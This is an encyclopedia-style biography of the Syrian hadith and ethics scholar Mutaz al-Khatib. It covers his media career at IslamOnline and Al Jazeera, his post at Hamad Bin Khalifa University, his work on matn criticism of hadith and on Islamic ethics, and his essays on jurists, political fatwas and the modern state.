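# Mutaz al-Khatib: career, scholarship and public writing

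## Education, media career and university post

Mutaz al-Khatib is a Syrian scholar of hadith and Islamic ethics who teaches at Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU) in Doha, Qatar. According to his HBKU staff profile, *Dr. Mutaz Alkhatib*, he is Associate Professor of Methodology and Ethics and directs the master's programme in Applied Islamic Ethics at the university's College of Islamic Studies. He is also a member of the college's Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics (CILE). Before joining the university in 2014, he worked for a Qatari ministry, the website IslamOnline and the television network Al Jazeera. English spellings of his name include Muetaz Alkhatib, Mu'taz Al Khatib and Motaz al-Khateeb.

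A few Arabic terms recur throughout his work. A hadith is a report of what the Prophet Muhammad said, did or approved. It consists of a text (matn) and a chain of transmitters (isnad), which records who passed the report to whom. Jurists use hadith alongside the Quran as a source of law, so a ruling can depend on the report behind it. Fiqh is Islamic jurisprudence, the body of rulings that jurists derive from those sources, and a faqih is a jurist. A fatwa is an answer to a religious or legal question, such as whether a certain kind of loan is permissible, and a mufti is a scholar qualified to give one. Fatwas are non-binding, so someone who receives one may ask another mufti.

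Maqasid are the higher objectives that jurists believe Islamic law serves. The Egyptian scholar Yusuf al-Qaradawi, the best-known guest of the television programme on which al-Khatib later worked, gave the usual list in *Interview with Sheikh Yusuf al-Qaradawi* (Schleifer, 2004): religion, spirit (more often translated as "life"), mind, progeny and wealth. A jurist who reasons from the maqasid asks which of these goods a rule protects, as well as what its wording requires.

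### Education

Al-Khatib earned a BA in Islamic Studies in 1997 and a BA in Arabic Literature from al-Azhar University in Cairo in 1998. He presumably studied for both at the same time, since he completed them only a year apart. He then earned an MA in 2002 and a PhD in 2009, both in Islamic Studies from Omdurman Islamic University in Sudan.

Sources differ on where he took his first degree, in 1997. Hamad Bin Khalifa University's (HBKU) profile places it in Damascus in the biographical part but names Omdurman in the list of qualifications. CILE's *Mutaz Al-Khatib* and its older profile, *Dr. Mu'taz A. Al Khatib*, also give Damascus. These biographies name the city but no university, so both versions could be right if he studied in Damascus for a degree that Omdurman awarded. This is a guess, as neither HBKU nor CILE explains the difference.

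Al-Khatib's doctoral thesis compared how hadith scholars and legal theorists criticise a report based on its text. A Beirut publisher published it as a book in 2011. He completed his MA and PhD in years when he also held jobs in Doha.

### The ministry and IslamOnline

In 1999, a year after his second BA, al-Khatib helped found the Intellectual Forum for Innovation (al-Multaqa al-Fikri li-l-Ibda'). Little about the forum is on record, but EUME, a Berlin fellowship programme he later joined, describes it on its page *Muetaz Alkhatib* as a new venue for critical work on Islamic thought.

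His first recorded job was at the Ministry of Endowments (Awqaf) in Doha. According to CILE, from 2000 to 2005 he was a researcher there and headed its media department. Endowments here are properties and funds that donors dedicate permanently to religious or charitable purposes. HBKU does not list the ministry among his posts, so CILE is the only source for the dates.

They also overlap with his next position. Hamad Bin Khalifa University lists him as editor-in-chief of the "Islam and Contemporary Affairs" section of IslamOnline.net from 2003 to 2008, while EUME dates the same work from 2004 to 2009. *IslamOnline.net* (2008), an article in the journal *Arab Media & Society*, is consistent with both ranges because it names "the Syrian academic Motaz al-Khateeb" as the section's editor in the winter of 2008.

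IslamOnline was then one of the most visited Islamic websites in Arabic and English. Maryam al-Hajari, a computing student at the University of Qatar, conceived it in 1996 after attending al-Qaradawi's course on zakat, the alms that Islam requires. The course gave her the idea that people might owe a share of their knowledge as well as their money. Hamid al-Ansari, a lecturer at the university's Sharia faculty, helped win the university's backing, and al-Qaradawi lent the project his name and promoted it on television. By the end of 2005 it had about 150 staff, roughly 85 per cent of them in Cairo, with management and technical support in Doha.

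Fatwas drew much of the site's traffic. Users could search muftis' existing fatwas or request a new one through a form. According to *IslamOnline.net*, the site differed from its rivals by also putting questions to psychologists, physicians and social scientists. The founders thought muftis often could not answer questions that required knowledge outside jurisprudence and theology. The site called these outside advisers experts or counsellors, never muftis. Al-Hajari described online fatwas as "decision supporters", meant to help people make up their own minds.

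Al-Khatib's section belonged to the same part of the Arabic site as the fatwa service. It carried essays on contemporary topics, comments on conferences and rather abstract analyses of political events, along with recordings of texts by al-Qaradawi and by Muhammad al-Sha'rawi, an earlier Egyptian television preacher. Contributors ranged from conservative to progressive, and their views appeared side by side. The site's declared outlook was *wasatiyya*, a self-described Islamic centrism associated with al-Qaradawi, and al-Khatib's role there was more to edit contributors' differing views than to issue rulings.

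Al-Khatib had left by the time the enterprise broke up. The Islamic studies scholar Amir Hamid told Fuchs (2011, *Globaler Mufti als Quotenhit*) that in March 2010 the site's Qatari backers objected to critical contributions by young Muslim bloggers and dismissed the Egyptian editorial team, along with al-Qaradawi, who had sided with it.

### Al Jazeera

While still at IslamOnline, al-Khatib also began working on *al-Sharia wa-l-Hayat* ("Sharia and Life"), Al Jazeera's religious talk show. Al-Qaradawi told Schleifer that the network had carried the show since its first day on air, in 1996. Station managers had asked for a religious programme, but al-Qaradawi disliked the word "religious", which to him suggested only doctrine, and they settled on a title that combined law and daily life.

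The programme followed the format of a Western political talk show. In each 45-minute episode, a journalist interviewed a religious expert on subjects ranging from raising children and the conduct of spouses to affairs of state. Hamid, who had analysed al-Qaradawi's appearances for a doctorate at the University of Zurich, told Fuchs that al-Qaradawi was the guest in at least half of the episodes and strongly influenced the choice of topics. The network broadcast the show on Sundays instead of Fridays, the Muslim day of congregational prayer, because al-Qaradawi also wanted to reach Muslims in the West and in Asia. Hamid put the weekly audience at up to 40 million, and *IslamOnline.net* put it at about 35 million. Neither figure comes with an explanation of how it was calculated, so both are best read as a sign that the audience was very large for a religious programme.

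Viewers could phone in to the programme. Schleifer asked whether this might undermine the Islamic ranking of knowledge, since anonymous callers with no training could give their opinions alongside a recognised scholar. Al-Qaradawi replied that it depended on the subject and the people, and that the audience was on the whole reasonably well informed.

Some episodes took up current political disputes. Between 1998 and 2003, before al-Khatib joined the staff, several dealt with the Turkish and French bans on the headscarf. Dabbous-Sensenig studied these episodes in *To Veil or Not to Veil* as a case of religious debate on television. Al-Khatib was on the staff during the Arab uprisings of 2011. In April of that year, Hamid told Fuchs that the three latest episodes had been entirely about politics, and that al-Qaradawi had called early in the protests for the Egyptian president, Hosni Mubarak,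 to resign.

Sources differ on al-Khatib's role on the show. Hamad Bin Khalifa University and CILE both call him its anchor from 2004 to 2013 in their biographies of him, but their dated lists of his posts give "Senior Producer, Religious and Intellectual Programs" at the Al Jazeera Network from 2005 to 2013. EUME says he was senior producer of this one programme from 2004 to 2012. Al Jazeera itself, in a speaker's biography for its annual forum, describes him as a producer of the show.

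The title "producer" is better supported than "anchor". His former employer and the Berlin programme he joined straight from the job both call him a producer, whereas "anchor" appears only in a biographical paragraph that HBKU and CILE reproduce in nearly the same words. He may have done both jobs, but neither institution names an episode he hosted. The sources differ slightly on when he started, possibly because he moved from occasional work to a staff post. Their difference over when he left coincides with his year in Berlin.

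The job brought him close to Yusuf al-Qaradawi, the most prominent Sunni jurist on Arab television. While in the job, he wrote the chapter *Yusuf al-Qaradawi as an Authoritative Reference (Marjiiyya)* (2009), which appeared in a scholarly volume on al-Qaradawi.

### Visiting posts

Al-Khatib continued his academic work alongside his television job. In 2006 he was a visiting fellow at the Zentrum Moderner Orient in Berlin, a research institute for the modern Middle East and neighbouring regions. He began teaching after his doctorate, as a visiting lecturer at the Islamic University of Beirut in 2010 and then at Qatar University's College of Sharia in 2010–2011.

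He returned to Berlin in 2012–2013 as a fellow of EUME ("Europe in the Middle East; the Middle East in Europe"), a programme of the Forum Transregionale Studien. His project was a history of the faqih in modern times. According to EUME, it aimed to place Islamic legal thought in the history of the modern state and to examine the tools that jurists use. In 2018–2019, when he was already on the HBKU faculty, he held another visiting post, in philosophy at the American University of Beirut.

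### Hamad Bin Khalifa University

HBKU appointed al-Khatib Assistant Professor of Methodology and Ethics in 2014 and promoted him to associate professor in 2020. Several pages still give the lower rank, including the biography on Al Jazeera's forum site, which must therefore date from between those years. CILE's oldest profile also lists him as assistant professor. It probably dates from before 2018, because it mentions his teaching at the Islamic University of Beirut and Qatar University but not at the American University of Beirut. A later CILE profile, *Mutaz Al-Khatib*, gives his rank as "Assistant Professor" in the opening text but includes the 2020 promotion in the list of posts below it.

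His title in the master's programme has also varied. Hamad Bin Khalifa University now dates his directorship from 2020. An earlier version of the university's page, *Dr. Mutaz Alkhatib*, described him as an associate professor and "Program Coordinator", as did *Dr. Mutaz al-Khatib*, the author's note on SyriaUntold, which published an article of his in March 2021. He became an associate professor in 2020, so he seems to have run the programme as coordinator for some time after his promotion. The university does not specify whether "director" was a new appointment or a new name for the same work. Global Institute's *Dr. Mutaz al-Khatib* lists a second affiliation, as Senior Associate Fellow. That page is undated but mentions a 2024 book, so it dates from that year or later.

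CILE, his academic home within the college, opened in January 2012. It draws on Islamic sources to study applied ethics, which deals with practical questions in particular areas of life. Hamad Bin Khalifa University lists twelve fields for the centre, including bioethics, economics, the environment, food, gender, media, migration and human rights, politics, and methodology, which is the subject in al-Khatib's title. Methodology concerns how scholars get from the sources to a judgement, including how they decide which texts count, how to read them, and how much weight to give their purposes.

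CILE's stated aim is to reform and renew Islamic legal and ethical thought, drawing on the Quran, the Sunna (the Prophet's example, known chiefly through hadith) and the higher objectives of Islam (maqasid). It brings together "scholars of texts", who know the religious sources, and "scholars of the context", who come from the natural and human sciences. For example, a geneticist would need to explain what a genetic test can show before a jurist could judge its use. The centre also wants to turn the maqasid from a theory about the law into a guide to practice. IslamOnline divided work in a similar way, with muftis and outside experts answering different parts of the public's questions, but CILE produces research and teaching, and its readers are mostly scholars. It publishes in Arabic, English and French, and al-Khatib edits a book series in the field.

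The MA in Applied Islamic Ethics teaches the same subject. Hamad Bin Khalifa University calls it the first of its kind and places al-Khatib's teaching post in both the programme and the research centre. CILE's research fields suggest what such a degree can cover, although the syllabus may differ. The degree is called "applied" because, unlike in a conventional degree in Islamic law or theology, students start from a practical field, such as medicine or the media, and ask what the Islamic ethical tradition has to offer there.

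From 2016 to 2019, al-Khatib was principal investigator of a project on genomics in the Gulf region and Islamic bioethical debate about it, which the project's premise held to be missing. The Qatar National Research Fund funded the project. His two later funded projects concern artificial intelligence, one for the study of Arabic Islamic sources and the other for media ethics. According to Hamad Bin Khalifa University, one runs until April 2027 and the other until July 2027.

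## Scholarship on hadith and Islamic ethics

Al-Khatib first specialized in hadith criticism, the study of which reports about the Prophet are reliable, and later turned mainly to ethics. He published his doctoral thesis in 2011 as *Radd al-hadith min jihat al-matn* ("Rejecting Hadith on the Basis of the Text"). In it, he asks when a scholar may reject a hadith because of its content, and compares the answers of hadith scholars, who collect and authenticate reports, with those of legal theorists, who study how jurists should derive law from them.

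Critics usually test a hadith through its isnad, or chain of transmitters, asking whether each transmitter was honest, had a good memory and could have met his named source. But even a reliable transmitter can make a mistake, so a report with a sound chain may still have a faulty text. The Turkish hadith scholar Çalgan (2023) writes in a detailed critique, *Reddu’l-Hadîs min Ciheti’l-Metn İsimli Çalışma Hakkında Bazı Mülahazalar*, that al-Khatib concentrated on such mistakes and on texts that critics rejected for their meaning. Al-Khatib thought that earlier Arabic studies had not dealt with them adequately.

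The subject also bears on religious reform, as al-Khatib explained in a later English chapter, *Hadith Criticism between Traditionists and Jurisprudents* (2020). Western scholars had mostly studied how Muslim critics judged chains of transmission, while Muslim modernists brought the criticism of texts into debate in the twentieth century. Reformers saw a lack of matn criticism as a sign that traditional scholars relied on faith at the expense of reason. Defenders of tradition tried to prove that hadith critics had examined texts all along, often citing later handbooks and works on forged hadith, such as those of Ibn al-Jawzi (d. 1201). Western scholars had paid less attention to legal theory, which al-Khatib made half of his comparison.

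### Two ways of judging a text

In al-Khatib's account, hadith scholars found errors in a text by comparing versions of the same report. They became suspicious when only one transmitter reported something, when one version had extra words, or when a transmitter contradicted others. For example, if four students of the same teacher reported a sentence and a fifth added a clause, a critic would have reason to doubt the addition.

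Legal theorists checked a hadith against outside evidence and could reject it if it contradicted reason, the Quran, a well-known practice of the Prophet or the consensus of scholars. Some also gave weight to analogy with established rulings and to the inherited practice of the community. A report from a single person looked doubtful if it concerned an everyday matter that affects nearly everyone, because many people should have passed on any rule the Prophet gave about it.

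Al-Khatib accepted that hadith scholars sometimes objected to a report's meaning, but he counted something as a criterion only if it was a general rule that one could derive from their practice. By this standard, he concluded, hadith scholars treated contradiction of the Quran only as supporting evidence. He also found nothing in the statements or practice of early hadith scholars to show that they used consensus, reason or the senses as criteria. He kept to this view even when medieval specialists contradicted it. Ibn Daqiq al-Id (d. 1302), for example, wrote that hadith scholars mostly recognise a forgery from its content and wording, but al-Khatib thought this was the method of jurists and legal theorists.

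### A disputed hadith about children who die

In one of the book's examples, scholars agreed that Muslim children who die go to paradise, but one hadith expresses hesitation about it. Ahmad ibn Hanbal (d. 855), the hadith critic after whom the Hanbali school of law is named, rejected the report because it contradicted this consensus. He also considered Talha, who transmitted it, a weak source.

Al-Khatib and Çalgan disagree about whether Ahmad first judged the hadith's text or its transmitter, Talha. Al-Khatib thought Ahmad's objection began with Talha, who was not a solid transmitter and was alone in reporting the hadith, so Ahmad would not accept a ruling against the consensus from him. Al-Khatib concluded that contradicting a consensus was hardly enough, by itself, for a hadith scholar to reject a report. Çalgan replied that Ahmad never mentioned Talha being alone, and that he considered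 Talha weak because of this very report, which would mean he judged the text first.

The order matters because early critics rated transmitters by examining what each person had transmitted, so a poor rating could result from an earlier judgement about a text. Al-Khatib describes this practice twice in his own book, which makes his reading of Ahmad harder to defend. If consensus was the only reason Ahmad gave, as Çalgan reports, Çalgan's interpretation fits the case better. A single case would not establish the kind of general rule al-Khatib was looking for, but Çalgan adds that Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj and al-Tirmidhi, who compiled two of the main Sunni hadith collections, also criticised reports for contradicting a consensus, and that al-Khatib left these examples out.

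### Reception of the argument

Çalgan objected that al-Khatib applied different standards to hadith scholars and legal theorists. Al-Khatib wrote that hadith scholars used reason only against plainly impossible reports, so he did not count it among their criteria. He described the same limit for legal theorists but counted reason among their criteria.

A similar problem arises with reports that contradict the Quran. Ibn Hibban (d. 965) rejected a report about performing ablutions with nabidh, a drink made by steeping dates or raisins in water. Its transmitter was unknown, nobody else reported it, and it contradicted the Quran and other authorities. Al-Khatib treated the unknown transmitter as the real flaw and the contradiction as additional evidence. Çalgan reversed this, arguing that an unknown transmitter only suggests that a report may be faulty, whereas contradicting the Quran is itself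 a fault.

Çalgan also thought al-Khatib had not searched widely enough. Al-Khatib wrote that he could find almost no examples of hadith scholars rejecting a report because it contradicted observation. Çalgan gave several, including one from the ninth-century critic Abu Hatim, who dismissed a saying that scholars do not become senile, naming some who had.

Çalgan praised al-Khatib's command of the handbooks. He mainly criticized the book for adding nothing new to earlier research on how hadith scholars judged texts, and he warned that it could mislead readers without a background in the subject. He was not a neutral reviewer, because he had already published articles on matn criticism by hadith scholars, and his own book on the question, *Muhaddisler Muhteva Tenkidi Yaptı Mı?* ("Did Hadith Scholars Practise Content Criticism?"), came out the same year as the review.

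Other research supports his side of the dispute. In *How We Know Early Ḥadīth Critics Did Matn Criticism*, Brown (2008) gave examples of matn criticism from the ninth and tenth centuries. He argued that the critics deliberately concealed it, presenting themselves as concerned only with chains of transmission to ward off attacks by rationalist opponents. If so, the rarity of their open objections to texts is weak evidence that they ignored texts.

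The 2020 chapter gives a shorter version of the comparison and adds differences between the schools of law. In *Hadith Criticism between Traditionists and Jurisprudents*, al-Khatib writes that ninth-century hadith specialists compared chains of transmission and discarded uncorroborated reports. Jurists of the time looked more at the text, partly because they often began with a rule they wanted to defend. Among the four Sunni schools, Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists worked most like hadith scholars, while Hanafi and Maliki jurists were more willing to test a hadith against the Quran and established practice.

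Reviewing the volume in which the chapter appeared, Ali (2021), in *Modern Hadith Studies*, called the chapter a welcome corrective. He took its main point to be that most matn criticism took place in legal theory, where scholars cared more about whether a report had authority and applied to a case than about whether it was authentic. He asked what al-Bukhari's collection, which has a uniquely high standing among Sunnis, would look like if it were revised by Hanafi or Maliki tests, and was unsure whether Hanafis and Malikis would accept that some of its reports were weak. He also asked whether these tests could work outside law, which is relevant to al-Khatib's later use of hadith in ethics.

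Al-Khatib returned to the two groups in *Qabul al-hadith* ("The Acceptance of Hadith", 2017). Its subtitle, which the bookseller Lehmanns gives in an author's note, is the same as that of the 2011 book, "A Study of the Methods of Hadith Scholars and Legal Theorists". The books therefore look like a pair, one about rejecting reports and the other about accepting them. In 2017 the Jordanian publisher Arwiqa also issued a new, 551-page edition of *Radd al-hadith*, which Yılmazlar (2020) reviewed in *Reddu’l-hadîs min ciheti’l-metni*.

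### Taha Abderrahmane and the trusteeship paradigm

Al-Khatib's work on ethics appears mainly in three volumes from the academic publisher Brill. He edited the earliest, *Islamic Ethics and the Trusteeship Paradigm* (2020), with Mohammed Hashas, a specialist in European Islam.

The book is about the Moroccan philosopher Taha Abderrahmane (b. 1944) and his modern Islamic theory of ethics. The theory's Arabic name, *i'timaniyya*, comes from a word for entrusting. According to CILE's *Studies in Islamic Ethics (SIE) Book Series*, the contributors examine how the theory developed and what it means for other fields, including Sufism, legal theory, communication, the environment and biomedical ethics. Some write in English and others in Arabic. Al-Khatib's other two Brill volumes deal mostly with much older sources.

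### Hadith as a source for ethics

*Hadith and Ethics through the Lens of Interdisciplinarity* came out of a seminar that al-Khatib convened at CILE in spring 2019. CILE dates the book to 2022, although its copyright page has 2023. Al-Khatib wrote the introduction and four of the twelve chapters. He dedicated the volume to his teachers Nur al-Din Itr and Abd al-Fattah Abu Ghudda, both Syrian hadith scholars, and to future hadith scholars who might connect their field with ethics.

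*Ḥadīth and Ethics through the Lens of Interdisciplinarity* examines what hadith can contribute to the study of ethics. Al-Khatib (2023) begins his introduction with an apparent inconsistency. The mainstream position in Islamic history was that people learn what is good and bad from revelation, whereas the rationalist Mu'tazila school believed they learn it from reason. The mainstream position should have made the Quran and hadith central to ethics as well as to law, but classical moral philosophers gave them little attention.

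Al-Khatib found the same neglect in modern scholarship. Bernard Carra de Vaux, writing in the *Encyclopaedia of Islam* in 1913, treated Islamic ethics as part of the Greek philosophical tradition. The Moroccan philosopher Muhammad Abid al-Jabiri acknowledged countless hadiths on ethics but left them out of his 2001 history because he wanted systematic works of theory. In 1991, Majid Fakhry looked for a theory of justice in hadith and did not find one. Al-Khatib objected that Fakhry had read only a few reports, from the chapters on faith and predestination in two collections, although other collections have chapters on justice itself.

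Richard Walzer and Hamilton Gibb wrote in 1960 that the whole body of hadith "constitutes a handbook of Islamic ethics". Al-Khatib agreed and tried to turn this observation into a field of study, which he calls hadith-based ethics.

Al-Khatib relates the Prophet's words, actions and character to the modern distinction between an ethics of action, which concerns what a person should do, and virtue ethics, which concerns what kind of person to be. The hadith collections contain plenty of ethical material even if ethics is defined narrowly. The chapter on manners in Abu Dawud's collection alone has more than 500 reports. Al-Khatib also sees ethical content in the study of hadith transmitters, because critics had to judge their honesty and conduct as well as their accuracy.

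Al-Khatib anticipated the objection that hadith collections contain no theory. He argued that a compiler such as al-Bukhari expressed his views through how he grouped reports and titled chapters, and that later commentators worked out the reasoning behind these choices. This only partly answers al-Jabiri. A chapter title can show what a compiler thought a report meant, but al-Jabiri was looking for authors who set out a theory and argued for it.

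Authenticity matters less here than in al-Khatib's earlier work. He wrote that even a hadith that is not sound can have value, because it at least reflects the norms of its time. This is reasonable for a historian, but a believer who wants to follow the Prophet's example still needs to know whether a report is true. Al-Khatib allows for both uses in his introduction, where he treats hadith as a guide drawn from revelation and as a historical record of early Muslim morality.

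Medieval scholars had already disagreed about this. In his chapter, Pieter Coppens examines shortened versions of a famous work by the theologian al-Ghazali (d. 1111). Ibn al-Jawzi and Ibn Qudama wrote them partly because they objected to al-Ghazali's use of unreliable hadiths about virtuous acts.

In one of his other chapters, al-Khatib studies short, general hadiths that earlier scholars regarded as foundations of Islam. He proposes using them as principles for reading the rest of the corpus, so that jurisprudence becomes one part of the study of hadith and no longer dominates it. Another chapter is a chronological, annotated list of hadith scholars' works on ethics, intended for future researchers.

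The chapter "Consult Your Heart" bears most directly on religious authority. In it, al-Khatib discusses two hadiths that seem to make a person's own self a source of moral judgement. Legal scholars mostly dealt with outward actions and with ijtihad, the independent reasoning of qualified jurists. But according to al-Khatib, they also recognised that a person's inner state matters in judging an action, and that ordinary people can exercise a form of ijtihad.

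### Classical works beyond philosophy

*Key Classical Works on Islamic Ethics* (2024) extends the argument from hadith to the whole classical tradition. CILE held a conference on the theme with Leuven University in December 2020. Qatar Living (2020) afterwards quoted al-Khatib as saying that the centre wanted to produce a moral discourse "rooted in the Islamic tradition" and open to modern global debates.

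The volume examines which works count as sources of Islamic ethics. In his *Introduction*, al-Khatib explains that this depends on how ethics is defined. Classical bibliographers treated *akhlaq*, the study of character, as a branch of practical wisdom concerned with how people govern themselves. Its purpose was to help them acquire virtues and avoid vices, and so reach perfection and happiness. Al-Khatib uses a broader definition that covers actions and duties as well as character. Under this definition, the sources include works of theology, jurisprudence, Sufism and medicine, as well as philosophy in the Greek tradition.

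Al-Khatib uses this definition in *Key Classical Works on Islamic Ethics* to dispute the idea that Islamic civilisation produced few works on ethics. The thirteen chapters cover texts from the ninth to the fourteenth century, including al-Ruhawi's book on the conduct of physicians and Miskawayh's philosophical work on purifying the soul. This range supports al-Khatib's claim, but he and earlier historians disagree partly about what to call ethics. Someone who reserves the word for systematic moral philosophy could accept that all these books exist and still think there are few works on ethics.

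Al-Khatib deals with this problem of classification in the opening chapter. *Mapping Islamic Ethical Sources* (al-Khatib, 2024) examines how modern scholars' ideas of ethics affect which sources they recognise and how they record and categorise them. He leaves for a separate study the question of whether to classify the Islamic ethical heritage within a philosophical or non-philosophical framework.

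He also wrote a chapter in Arabic on the jurist al-Izz ibn Abd al-Salam (d. 1262). According to the table of contents in CILE's *New Book Release*, the chapter covers three of the jurist's works and presents him as a founder of Islamic ethics as a multidisciplinary field. If so, the approach that al-Khatib recommends to modern scholars has a medieval precedent.

### The journal and the book series

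Hamad Bin Khalifa University names al-Khatib as a founding member of the *Journal of Islamic Ethics* and of the book series *Studies in Islamic Ethics*, and as editor-in-chief of the series. He edited a themed issue on the Quran and ethics in the journal's first volume, published in 2017. The papers came from a CILE seminar he had organised in January 2015.

CILE publishes the series with Brill and accepts books in English and Arabic on historical and contemporary ethics. Three of the seven volumes so far are al-Khatib's, and the others deal with genomics, migration, end-of-life care and stories in the Quran. His fellow editors are Peter Adamson, Nuha Alshaar, Mohammed Ghaly and Ray Jureidini. The series uses double-blind peer review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's identity. This is a useful safeguard because the editor-in-chief has also edited several of the books.

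### Genomics and abortion

Al-Khatib's work in applied ethics includes two medical subjects, one of which is genomics. The Gulf genomics project he led from 2016 to 2019 was titled "Indigenizing Genomics in the Gulf Region (IGGR): The Missing Islamic Bioethical Discourse". Genomics, the study of an organism's complete set of DNA, can raise medical questions such as whether to tell patients about a disease they may develop years later, or whether their relatives should know. The word "indigenizing" suggests that the project aimed to discuss such questions in terms of the region's own moral traditions.

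CILE held a seminar on genomics in 2017, during al-Khatib's project. It published the results in 2018 as *Islamic Ethics and the Genome Question*, the first volume in the series. According to CILE, the contributors agreed that both the subject and the Islamic tradition were too broad for quick answers to immediate questions. CILE does not attribute this view to al-Khatib individually or connect the seminar with his project.

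He also contributed to *Abortion: Global Positions and Practices, Religious and Legal Perspectives* (Springer, 2021). CILE lists him as a contributing author but does not give his chapter's title or his position on abortion.

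## Public writing on violence, the state and Syria

Al-Khatib has published extensively in Arabic newspapers and magazines, according to Hamad Bin Khalifa University. His political writing is mainly about the Syrian uprising of 2011 and what happens to religious authority when a modern state takes control of the law, a subject he wrote about from his years at IslamOnline until at least 2017.

### Jurists and the modern state

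Al-Khatib set out his view of religious authority in a short essay, *al-Fiqh wa-l-faqih wa-l-dawla al-haditha* ("Jurisprudence, the Jurist and the Modern State"). The essay is undated, but he cites fatwas from December 2005 and signs as editor of "Islam and Contemporary Affairs", his section at IslamOnline. He left that post in 2008 or 2009, so he must have written it between December 2005 and his departure.

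He begins with how Islamic law traditionally divided public roles. The first duty of the imam, here meaning the ruler, was to protect religion. Jurists, judges and muftis had their own tasks, and sharia bound all of them, including the ruler. When jurists disagreed on a public matter, the imam could choose one of their opinions and make it binding on everyone, which kept the community united.

In al-Khatib's account, the modern state broke up this arrangement. It took its law from secular sources, and its president no longer had a duty to protect religion. Jurists lost most of their influence on government, but many Muslims still looked to them for guidance. These Muslims had to obey laws that differed from what they thought religion required.

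Jurists also lost influence to politicians, intellectuals, physicians and social scientists. Al-Khatib thought the jurists were partly responsible. He wrote that some earlier jurists had also mastered medicine, philosophy or astronomy, but that most jurists today know only jurisprudence.

Islamic movements tried to fill the gap. Their scholars, whom al-Khatib calls "activist" jurists, began to issue what he calls "political fatwas", rulings on wars, elections and boycotts. A jurist who issues one speaks to the public about a decision that belongs to the state, and so takes over part of the imam's old role without the power to enforce anything. Al-Khatib credited these jurists with reviving Islamic thinking about public affairs, but he saw several problems in what they did.

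Al-Khatib criticized how activist jurists reason about politics. Jurists traditionally extend the law by analogy, for example by applying the ban on grape wine to other drinks because they also intoxicate. Analogy was little help with parliaments and foreign occupations, so activist jurists weighed benefits against harms instead. Yet they still expressed their conclusions in the five categories of Islamic law, in which an act is obligatory, recommended, permitted, disliked or forbidden. Al-Khatib objected that nobody can be certain what is beneficial in politics, so a political estimate seldom justifies calling something obligatory or forbidden.

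This objection is weaker than it looks, because jurists accept merely probable evidence in much of the law. For instance, they base duties on hadiths with sound chains of transmission, though most of these are only probably authentic. Al-Khatib's better argument is that activist jurists lack the information that officials and their expert advisers have. A jurist can study a hadith's transmitters as well as anyone, but he does not know what governments are negotiating in private.

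Political fatwas also contradict each other. During the Gulf wars, jurists close to governments and jurists from Islamic movements issued conflicting rulings, and some jurists confused their own group's interests with those of all Muslims. Defenders of political fatwas compared these conflicts to the long-accepted differences between the schools of law. Al-Khatib replied that the schools differ over matters such as worship and contracts, where two people can follow different opinions without trouble, but a community cannot both go to war and stay out of it.

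Al-Khatib was most concerned that political fatwas create new religious duties. His main example was the Iraqi parliamentary election of December 2005, held under foreign occupation. In the days before the vote, the jurists Yusuf al-Qaradawi and Ali al-Qaradaghi declared it a religious duty to take part. Al-Khatib asked whether a Muslim who stayed at home had sinned, and whether God would reward those who voted. He also asked whether a jurist who gives such a ruling can separate his own political position from what he presents as God's law.

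Al-Khatib's jobs at IslamOnline and Al Jazeera had brought him close to al-Qaradawi, but he still used al-Qaradawi's fatwa to illustrate the problem. Those jobs therefore do not reliably indicate his opinions.

Two ideas of politics underlie the dispute. Ibn Nujaym, a sixteenth-century Hanafi jurist, defined politics as what a ruler does for a benefit he sees, even if no specific text supports the action. The Lebanese jurist Faysal Mawlawi held that politics now involves the whole of society, including parties and trade unions. Al-Khatib links this wider definition to political Islam, which made social and legal change part of being religious. He cites the Tunisian Islamist leader Rashid al-Ghannushi, who holds that anyone who rejects this "comprehensive Islam" has incomplete faith.

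Al-Khatib blamed states as well as jurists. He wrote that states had excluded the jurists and abandoned a large legal heritage, and that only a new relationship between jurisprudence and the state could solve the problem. As a precedent, he pointed to nineteenth-century Tunisia under the statesman Khayr al-Din, where officials and religious reformers briefly worked together to build a modern state, and where arguments from the maqasid became popular.

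The essay is more convincing about the problem than the remedy, because al-Khatib does not explain who should settle disagreements between jurists today. If a president regained the imam's power to choose one opinion and impose it, conflicting fatwas would matter less, but an authoritarian president could use it to declare opposition sinful.

### Fatwas for and against the Arab uprisings

The uprisings of 2011 made the question urgent, because both governments and protesters wanted religious backing. Al-Khatib examined the resulting fatwas in *al-Faqih wa-l-dawla fi al-thawrat al-arabiyya* ("The Jurist and the State in the Arab Revolutions"), a 2014 article in the journal *Tabayyun*. This scholarly article continues the argument of the essay. His central thesis, which he dates to 2008, is that the problems of contemporary Islamic jurisprudence come from its relationship with the modern nation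 state, which broke with the legal heritage. The undated essay contains the same thesis and may be where he first set it out.

According to al-Khatib, jurists had responded to the modern state by dividing into activists and traditionalists. During the uprisings, this became a sharper division between the "jurist of the revolution" and the "jurist of the state". His evidence is fatwas, sermons and public statements from the five countries that had uprisings. He describes the fatwa as a battleground on which the parties fought both the state and the revolution.

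The old labels, "activist" and "traditional", refer to a jurist's general approach, whereas the new ones, "revolution" and "state", refer to the side he took in a particular conflict. A jurist could in principle support the protesters in one country and the government in another.

### The political books and the 2017 lecture

Three years later, al-Khatib published a book on religious violence, *al-Unf al-mustabah* (Cairo, 2017). Hamad Bin Khalifa University, which lists him as the author, translates the title as "Violence made permissible: 'Sharia' versus the people and the state". *Mustabah* describes something that people treat as permitted, and jurists have long used related words for the claim that someone's life or property may lawfully be taken.

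In the subtitle, "sharia" confronts both the community and the state, which suggests that the book is mainly about groups that invoke religious law against them, rather than about violence by governments. The university's translation puts "Sharia" in quotation marks, as if to separate what such groups call sharia from the law itself.

Judging by its title, a book from the previous year, *The State Dilemma between Islamists and Secularists* (2016), seems to return to the subject of the essay. It is unclear whether al-Khatib wrote or edited it. Global Institute lists it among the books he has "written and edited", but states his role for only two of them. It gives no role for the 2016 book, but it also gives none for the 2024 volume on classical works, which he certainly edited. Hamad Bin Khalifa University's list omits the 2016 book, although it includes other volumes he edited.

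On 25 October 2017, al-Khatib gave a public lecture in Doha on what religious scholars owe to the state and to society. In its invitation, *Religious Scholar and Political Ruler* (2017), CILE listed the four questions he would discuss. Two were about how scholars should behave within the structures of a modern state and where they should stand between the people and those in power when they represent religious authority. Another was about the resources they use in issuing fatwas.

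In the last question, CILE asked what motivates some muftis and preachers to join "repressive and sometimes violent political struggles". Al-Khatib's earlier essay was mostly about jurists who overestimated what their methods could achieve and so confused believers. The lecture went further by also covering scholars who take part in repression, and their motives as well as their reasoning.

### The Syrian uprising as a conflict over narratives

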